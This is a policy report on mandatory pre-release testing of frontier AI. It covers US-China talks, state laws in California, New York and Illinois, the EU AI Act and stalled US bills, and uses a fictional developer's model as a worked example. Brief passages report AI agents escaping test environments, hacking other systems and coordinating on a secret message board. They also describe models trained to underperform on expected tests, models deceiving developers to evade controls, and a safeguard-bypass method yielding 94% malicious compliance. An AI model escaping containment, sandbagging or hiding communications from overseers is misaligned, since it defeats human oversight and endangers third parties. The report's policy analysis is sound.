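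A law could instead require American cloud companies to host only models that have passed the required tests. This would reach many ordinary business users, who rent computers and want to avoid legal trouble, but not a criminal with a private copy or anyone who had downloaded the model before the regulator acted. It would also make American companies bear the cost of a Chinese developer's decision not to test.

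Open weights let testers evaluate a model without the developer's permission. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models found that the most secure of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The evaluation could warn users, such as a bank choosing a model, but it came too late to prevent the release because anyone could already download the models.

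This weakens the case for testing American models for one type of harm. If an attacker can already download a Chinese model that is equally good at hacking, delaying Kestrel prevents very little. The case is strongest when the American model can do something no open model can, which is most likely with frontier models, at least for the months before an open model catches up.

### What the two governments have agreed

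A joint promise to test would remove much of the unfairness. The two governments have started to talk about AI risks, but they have not promised to test anything.

On September 20, 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping visited the White House later that week and called for safeguards, while Trump resisted curbs.

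Both governments then published short accounts of their agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two texts, which are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, though the American text calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese text calls it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

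In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Straits Times. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that he did not say when the incident channel would start. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear, for example, whether the United States would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

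Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump rejected global AI regulation the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

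Bessent announced the most specific result on television the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

| Subject | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI risks | Matching statements from both governments | Any duty to act on what they discuss |
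| Channel for AI incidents | Matching statements from both governments | A threshold for alerts, staff and a starting date |
| Sharing methods for testing models | Bessent's prepared speech | A Chinese commitment, and any duty to test |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's spoken account in a television interview | An explanation of how it would work |

Talks can still be useful without a treaty. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials said talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts also see room for cooperation on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity, despite a lack of trust. But a member of Congress who worries about China could not cite such talks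 or cooperation as proof that Chinese companies will face the same tests.

### Why each side would struggle to check the other

If the two governments promised to test every frontier model for hacking and weapons skills, each would want to know whether the other had kept its word.

A treaty on AI would be harder to verify than a nuclear treaty, because inspectors and satellites can count missiles. An AI model is a file that a company can copy in minutes and store in another building. From the outside, a data centre that trains an undeclared model also looks much like one that serves customers.

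Inspectors could first compute a digital fingerprint of the model a company shows them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. If the model on the computers that serve the public later produced the same code, inspectors would know that the company had released the model they tested. This check requires access to those computers, which neither country would readily grant. It also would not detect a second, stronger model that the company never declared.

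The two countries would also have trouble testing each other's models. American officials would not want to show Chinese inspectors a good test of weapons knowledge, since the questions could reveal secrets. Chinese officials would worry that American inspectors might steal the model or look for weaknesses to use later. And a developer could train its model to do badly on the tests it expected, so a low score would give little assurance that a rival country's model was safe.

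Some things are easier to verify. Either side can download an open-weight model and test it alone. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so governments might be able to agree on inspections of the biggest data centres. Inspections could reveal an undeclared training run, but they would not show whether anyone had tested the resulting model properly.

These problems are a strong objection to making an American law conditional on a Chinese one. If Congress required testing only once it could verify that China was doing the same, it might wait for decades. A domestic law makes sense without Chinese cooperation if its burdens are small enough that the United States would want it even if China did nothing.

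### Rivalry as a reason to test

Competition with China can also be an argument for mandatory testing. A government that expects a rival to use AI in attacks wants to know what the newest models can do before the rival has them. Chinese companies may copy an American model's abilities soon after its release, and spies may steal the weights even earlier. If officials first learn about a new hacking skill on release day, they have no time to warn anyone.

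The response to Mythos is an example. The Daily Signal reports that Bessent said in May that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their systems, and would do the same with smaller banks. The banks had time to do this because Anthropic chose to hold the model back, which no law required.

Some politicians who take a hard line on China support mandatory testing. A bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally, and that he wanted to "firm it up" so that it would continue.

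In June the administration used export controls against an American model, which suggests that it already saw frontier models as a matter of national security and was willing to slow a release for that reason. Since it did this without a statute, its officials can hardly argue that every delay helps China.

But testing for security reasons would have limits. A security agency would look for skills that matter in a conflict, such as hacking and weapons design, and would have little reason to study a chatbot's effect on teenagers. If it found that Kestrel was very good at breaking into networks, it might prefer to use Kestrel against China instead of asking Alder to remove the skill. It would also keep most results secret. Representative Trahan, whose bill would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, wants the work done where the public can see it, "rather than buried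 inside the national security apparatus".

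## Where binding rules have passed, what was given up?

California and New York passed binding rules on frontier AI only after dropping a proposed ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and after cutting the maximum fines by at least 90%. Illinois added a requirement for outside audits in 2026, but the auditors will check whether a company follows the law and won't have to test its models. The European Union kept a requirement that developers evaluate the most capable models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those that don't.

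### California's first bill

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or help cause a disaster, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage, and could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

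The maximum fine depended on the cost of training. Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, spent $500 million on computing power to train its model Kestrel. If Alder then broke the law and somebody got hurt, California could have fined it up to $50 million, 10% of that sum, and up to $150 million for a later violation.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. So did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, who thought it would do more harm than good. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, supported it. Developers of open-weight models particularly disliked the shutdown duty because they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Legislators limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. In August 2024 they also dropped a planned state agency and narrowed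 the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic cautiously approved of these changes, but they did not satisfy OpenAI or Meta.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by size and cost, although a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous. He said the bill might therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards even to its most basic functions.

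### What California passed instead

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, whistleblower protections and the duty to report serious incidents. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the audit and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

The new law does not resolve Newsom's objection about size. It still selects models by computing power, and it places most of its duties on developers with high revenue. According to its own opening findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, smaller companies' models may also become dangerous and need further legislation. Newsom more likely changed his mind because the duties had become much lighter. A threshold that misses a dangerous model or catches a harmless one matters less when the law mostly requires companies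 to publish documents.

A summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the Senate's final vote. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that vote as 29 to 8 on September 13.

The law does impose some duties that SB 1047 lacked. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must publish the results of their risk assessments by the time they release a model, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

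But a company can change its own standards. Suppose Alder promises in its safety framework not to release any model that can complete AISI's 32-step network attack, and Kestrel completes it. If Alder releases Kestrel anyway, it breaks its framework and risks a fine of up to $1 million. If it amends the framework first, it can release Kestrel legally and has 30 days to publish the amendment and its reasons. Alder would still have to publish a summary of the test result by the release date. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training, and nothing in the law prevented it.

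Some of the duties also carry no fine. A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. The attorney general cannot fine it under SB 53 for failing to do so, because the penalty clause covers only large developers. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap. It would matter most for a well-funded startup with a very capable model but few customers.

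### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill in June 2025. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation.

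The bill also counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, unless the use was for purposes such as training or evaluation. If Alder's engineers had used Kestrel to run the company's computer network, for example, the ban on unreasonable risk would have applied before any customer had access to Kestrel.

Before the bill passed, legislators removed a yearly outside audit and protections for employees who reported dangers, both of which were in an earlier New York State Senate draft. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) both say the audit was removed after the bill passed, which does not match the printed bills. The governor's negotiations therefore can't explain the loss of the audit, although they explain most of the other changes.

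In New York, a governor can sign a bill after legislative leaders agree to amend it the following year. Governor Kathy Hochul often uses these "chapter amendments", according to MultiState. She complained that the RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her proposed amendments replaced the whole text, and legislators at first could not accept them, City & State New York (2025) reports. The changes followed pressure from the technology industry, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

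Hochul had a point about specificity, since developers could not have known exactly which risks the original bill treated as "unreasonable" until a court decided. But the rewritten law, which she signed in March 2026, mostly solves this by letting each company set its own risk thresholds. It copies much of SB 53 and drops the ban on risky deployment, the requirement to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, and the provision for court orders. It now covers models distilled from a frontier model only if they pass the computing threshold themselves.

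The legislators did win some provisions that California lacks. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. It creates an office in the state's financial services department that can write further rules and charge developers for its costs. It also requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, which gives the state a slightly better argument against a vague one.

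### The Illinois audit

Illinois went further than California, and its bill still met almost no opposition in the legislature. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, while three trade groups, NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. According to the NYU Stern Center, the groups argued that an audit was premature because AI had no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. The Center replied that the audits would not start until 2028, so auditors had time to prepare.

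About eighteen months may be enough to train auditors, but vague frameworks are a harder problem. The centre cites a company that says it "may also solicit external expert input". An auditor can't find a violation of that sentence, because the company complies whether or not it seeks the input.

However, the audit covers more than the framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check compliance with a whole section of the law, including its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Alder announced that Kestrel was poor at hacking but Alder's internal tests showed the opposite, an auditor who read those tests should report the discrepancy. Alder could still pass the audit, though, if it honestly reported the results of a badly designed test.

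Legislators changed the audit requirements between May and the final vote. The first version, Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), would have started audits in 2027 and required auditors to report every violation they identified. The final law starts audits a year later and requires auditors to report only "material deviations". The May version would have let state officials request the audit report with only the redactions federal law required. The final law also lets the company remove trade secrets and security details from the copy officials receive. The attorney general, who alone can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, may therefore not see all the evidence when deciding whether to sue.

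The final version also made the auditor more independent. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Anthropic's proposal to assign evaluators at random would reduce the auditor's temptation to be lenient.

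A developer may follow an approved federal standard instead of the Illinois law, but only if that standard also requires outside audits. This condition would not preserve the audit requirement if Congress or a court overrode the state law altogether.

### The European Union

The EU started work on its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and added rules for general-purpose models later. In June 2023 the European Parliament wanted every developer of a foundation model to reduce the model's risks through testing and to involve independent experts. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for these models. France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha.

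The compromise divided models into two groups. Developers of most general-purpose models have to provide documentation and respect copyright, while those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Act does not require approval before release, and the Parliament's proposal to involve independent experts remains only in a voluntary code of practice.

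The code explains how a developer can meet its duties. Independent experts led the drafting, with close to 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. The experts published three drafts before the final version, which came out in July 2025, two months late. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the biggest developers had privileged access to the drafters.

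The final code says outside evaluators should examine a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. The second exception is a sensible response to a shortage of evaluators, but it gives a company a reason not to look hard. A company that signs must send the Commission a report on each model at about the time of release, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

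Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it complies.

Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine the developer. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

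Lawyers disagree about whether these powers cover models that a company is still testing. In October 2026 the Commission reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

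The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the escape and the attack on another company's computers may not count as such testing, because the Act defines it as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. The Commission has a better argument in its 2025 guidelines, which treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and expect developers to manage systemic risks throughout. If a court rejected that interpretation, European law would require Alder to evaluate Kestrel for the market but might not cover an accident during the evaluation.

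The table compares the rules using the five-step ladder from voluntary promises to approval before release. Amounts after "then" apply to later violations.

| Law or bill | Main threshold | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Assess models, keep a shutdown ability, hire an auditor, withhold unreasonably risky models | Attorney general | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | 3, with a compliance audit |
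| California, SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework, publish model reports, report incidents | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 2 |
| New York, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Publish a safety plan, keep repeatable test records, withhold unreasonably risky models | Attorney general | $10 million, then $30 million | 3 |
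| New York, as rewritten in 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports and registration | Attorney general, with a new state office for oversight | $1 million, then $3 million | 2 |
| Illinois (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Similar to New York's final law, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Attorney general, with a state agency for registration | $1 million, then $3 million | 2, with a compliance audit |
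| EU AI Act (2024) | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3, with part of 4 |

### Why these rules passed

California comes close to a natural experiment. SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and went to the same governor from a legislature controlled by the same party. The biggest difference was that SB 53 replaced duties to assess and withhold models with duties to disclose. This is good evidence that disclosure was easier to enact, though other things had changed too. Newsom had received a report on frontier AI from experts he appointed after the veto, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote.

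One-party control probably helped less than it seems. Democrats held the governor's office and both chambers in California, New York and Illinois, which made it easier to get a vote. But California's governor vetoed SB 1047, New York's had the RAISE Act rewritten, and no House Republican in Illinois voted against the audit requirement.

The size of their markets gave lawmakers some power over companies. State legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a developer could hardly stop selling there to avoid publishing a safety framework. The EU has the same advantage on a larger scale. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard.

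Governments may pass weaker rules when they host the industry. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, passed the lightest of these laws. Illinois, which has none of the largest developers, added an audit, and the EU, which has few, requires evaluation. France and Germany also tried to weaken the European rules when they thought their own companies might suffer. There are too few cases to show that hosting the industry leads to weaker rules, but politicians have an obvious reason to worry more about companies that employ local voters and pay local taxes.

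By exempting smaller developers from the main duties, the states also left most startups with little reason to fight the bills. Later states could pass bills more easily by copying a law that companies already obeyed, but this spread California's concessions too. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois adopted its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

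### Do the rules still do anything?

The American laws are weak as testing rules but reasonable as disclosure rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Support from a free-market think tank that opposes licensing suggests that the laws aren't very burdensome. They still have some use, since a company can now be fined for breaking a promise that it could once have dropped quietly.

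The first public dispute about such a promise, reported by Fortune, came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. Before SB 53, such an accusation would have threatened only the company's reputation, but now the attorney general can take the company to court. The dispute also shows that a developer can benefit from unclear wording in a framework it wrote itself.

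The Hugging Face break-in in July was a harder case. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in known damage, so OpenAI's duty to report it would depend mainly on whether the agents' secret message board counted as that kind of deception. The law also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test qualifies.

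New York's original bill would have covered the break-in more clearly. Its reportable incidents included a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if either showed an increased risk of critical harm. The bill would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. The rewritten law takes effect on January 1, 2027, almost six months after the break-in.

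On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the state wins, the case could do more to change how companies run tests than the fines in SB 53, which doesn't provide for court orders requiring developers to change their safety practices. But a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a duty to prevent attacks, because it comes only after one has happened.

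Nobody appears to have paid a fine under SB 53 in its first eleven months. That could mean companies obey the law, that the attorney general has been cautious, or that the law requires so little that it is hard to break. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from public records requests. California must begin publishing anonymised incident summaries in January 2027, New York in January 2028 and Illinois by January 2029.

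European enforcement may produce evidence sooner. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. An investigation would test the research exemption and the Commission's willingness to fine large American companies.

California may also reconsider what it gave up. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that state lawmakers want to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Auditors who worked there all year could see how a company prepared a dangerous test, which a yearly review of documents might miss. But they would also work alongside the people they were checking, so the bill would need to protect their independence at least as well as the Illinois law does.

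## Why has the US Congress not passed a testing requirement?

Congress has not required AI testing because opponents can stop a bill at several points, and because supporters of testing disagree about whether federal law should replace state AI laws. Many Republicans will accept federal requirements only if they replace state ones, while many Democrats and safety groups won't give up state laws for a federal law that may be weaker. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

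### How a bill can fail

To become law, a bill normally needs approval from a committee and the full membership in the House of Representatives, then from both in the Senate, and then the president's signature. A bill that is likely to pass each of these five steps can still be unlikely to become law. If it had a 70% chance at each step, and the steps were independent, its overall chance would be about 17%.

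A committee's chair decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. For AI safety bills in the Senate, that chair has mainly been Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who leads the Commerce Committee. Cruz cancelled a markup planned for before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

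House committees did more, approving 11 AI bills over the summer, one of which would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. But none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Speaker, Mike Johnson, largely controls which bills get a vote, and he did not want one on AI safety. The House did take up a bill on September 16 about data centres' effect on electricity costs.

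House members can bypass the Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 of them sign. They did this in November 2025 to get a vote on releasing the Jeffrey Epstein files. But a Republican who signs one publicly defies the party's leaders, and few are likely to do that for AI testing while voters care more about other issues.

Congress also had little time. Duball's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026) reported that, as of July 21, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year. They had to deal with the Iran war and government funding too, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) noted in April. In September, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told Roll Call that he saw no AI proposal close to a vote, citing the tight timetable and other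 priorities.

In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate on most bills until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Republicans held 53 seats in 2026, so a testing bill that every Democrat supported still needed 13 Republican votes. Ending debate can take several days even with 60 votes, so leaders are reluctant to try it for a bill that may fail. Certain budget bills need only a simple majority, but their provisions must mainly concern taxes and spending, so a testing requirement would probably not qualify.

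Congress can override a presidential veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In January 2026 the House failed to override Trump's vetoes of two minor bills, one of them about a water pipeline in Colorado, although Congress had passed both without recorded opposition. In his first term, Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over their users' posts, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021. Members of both parties strongly want to pass the defence bill, so a testing requirement would be safer from a veto inside it than on its own.

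### The 45-day bill

A senator can try to skip all the Senate steps by asking for unanimous consent to pass a bill at once. The Senate handles much of its uncontroversial business this way, but a single objection defeats the request.

On September 29, the day AI companies signed the White House accord, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Cruz objected, as Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports.

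The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, which would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report a safety or security incident within 30 days, or within 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

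In the earlier example, where a new model adds a tenth to Anthropic's sales, a 45-day delay would defer about $0.86 billion in sales. The amount would be smaller if the board's work overlapped with the company's own final checks.

Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China. He warned Congress against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

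His complaint about haste was fair. The bill did not yet have a number, and unanimous consent is a poor way to create a regulator because it leaves little room for debate or amendments. But Cruz also controlled the slower route through committee. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported the same day that his talks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had stalled. Cruz told them he was frustrated that any markup would have to wait until the "lame duck" session between the election and January.

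Senator Warner said that every member he had spoken to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Even if so, members who agree on that can still disagree about what a bill should say. Warner probably expected an objection to his request, since senators often make such requests to force an opponent to take a public position. He promised to keep pushing the bill after the election, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

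The day after blocking Warner's bill, Cruz blocked one from a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) describes his objection as part of a long quarrel between the two over AI regulation.

### What the main proposals would do

The proposals differ on who would test models and whether anyone could stop a release. The table lists their terms as the sponsors or negotiators have described them.

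| Proposal | Who tests or checks | What triggers it | Power to stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner bill | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Planned release of a frontier model | None announced, but the board's standards are enforceable | No override announced |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Deployment of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers that don't take part may not deploy | No override |
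| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte-Trahan) | Independent auditors | Size of the developer and how advanced its models are | None announced | Overrides state laws on AI development for three years |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks | In dispute | Most advanced capabilities | Government could block some releases; developers could go to court | Overrides state AI laws |
| Cantwell framework | Government and outside testers | Frontier models under NIST standards | Undecided | Cantwell opposes an override if the federal standard is weak |
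| Lieu-Moran bill | No testing programme | Emergencies, including loss of control | Homeland Security Department could order a shutdown | No override announced |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Outside reviewers | Frontier models | Emergency power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger | States may set stronger rules |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, introduced in September 2025, comes closest to a plain testing requirement. It would ban developers from deploying an advanced model without taking part in the Energy Department's testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. But a developer that took part could still release a model that did badly on the tests, unless Congress later added a stricter rule.

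The Senate talks between Cruz, Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, went further. According to Stan, who summarises a Reuters report, their draft would create a duty of care, a legal obligation on developers to build products designed to prevent catastrophes. The government could also block some releases, though the negotiators had not settled how much power it would have. Cruz has said the aim is to prevent biological and nuclear catastrophes. A law limited to those dangers would probably not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

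The FRONTIER Act would apply different duties to developers of different sizes. These duties include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is more than any state requires, but a developer that passed its audit would still decide when to release a model.

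A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, focuses on what happens after something goes wrong. It would fine a company up to $2 million a day for lacking a "kill switch" and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The larger fine is about a ninth of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That would be a serious penalty for keeping a minor product running, but a company might be tempted to pay it to keep its main model running.

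Maria Cantwell of Washington state, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework in October under which NIST would set safety standards, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she co-sponsored a bill earlier in the year under which the federal AI centre would develop only voluntary testing standards. Her position changed considerably within months, but the framework contains no bill text, and an aide said the penalties had not been decided.

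Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the most recent proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. It would combine published safety frameworks and incident reports with outside checks, fines and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the text.

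### The bargain over state laws

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws. Congress can set a "floor", a minimum that states may exceed, or a "ceiling", which stops them from going further. AI companies mostly want a ceiling so that they have one set of rules to follow, which means supporters of mandatory testing can bargain by offering to accept one. If they accept a ceiling in return for a weak law, they lose both the states' rules and their bargaining power.

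In May 2025, in the first big attempt to block state AI laws, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on them, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Budget bills do not need 60 votes in the Senate, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium after a campaign led by Cantwell and Blackburn, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*.

That count exaggerates the opposition. Blackburn had briefly agreed to a five-year version with Cruz before abandoning it, and once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, its supporters had little reason to vote for it. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* attributes the defeat to opposition among Republicans. This is probably right, because Republicans held 53 seats and could have passed the moratorium without Democratic votes.

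Supporters of preemption then tried to add it to the annual defence bill, and failed again. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. The order directed federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and to limit those states' access to some federal money, including broadband funds, according to Mollenkamp in *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law forbids the state law. Threatening to withhold federal money works only on states that need it. New York completed its frontier AI law in March 2026, three months after the order, and Illinois passed its own in July. The order may have discouraged other states from trying to pass similar laws.

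Trump asked Congress in March 2026 for a national framework that would override state AI laws. A week later, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that Republicans disagreed about AI's effects on voters and children. Democrats complained that Republicans were leaving them out. Politico's *Trump's partisan AI pitch stalls on the Hill* (2026) reports that House leaders had not renewed a bipartisan AI task force, and that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said he was thinking of stepping back from an issue that had "become rapidly partisan".

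In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan offered a more serious trade. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year but frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although Trahan helped write it. Industry, civil society and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act followed in July.

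On testing alone, the trade looks better for safety advocates than their reaction suggests. The three state frontier laws mostly require companies to publish documents, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028, so a federal law with regular audits could do more than the laws it replaced. The freeze on state laws would also end after three years.

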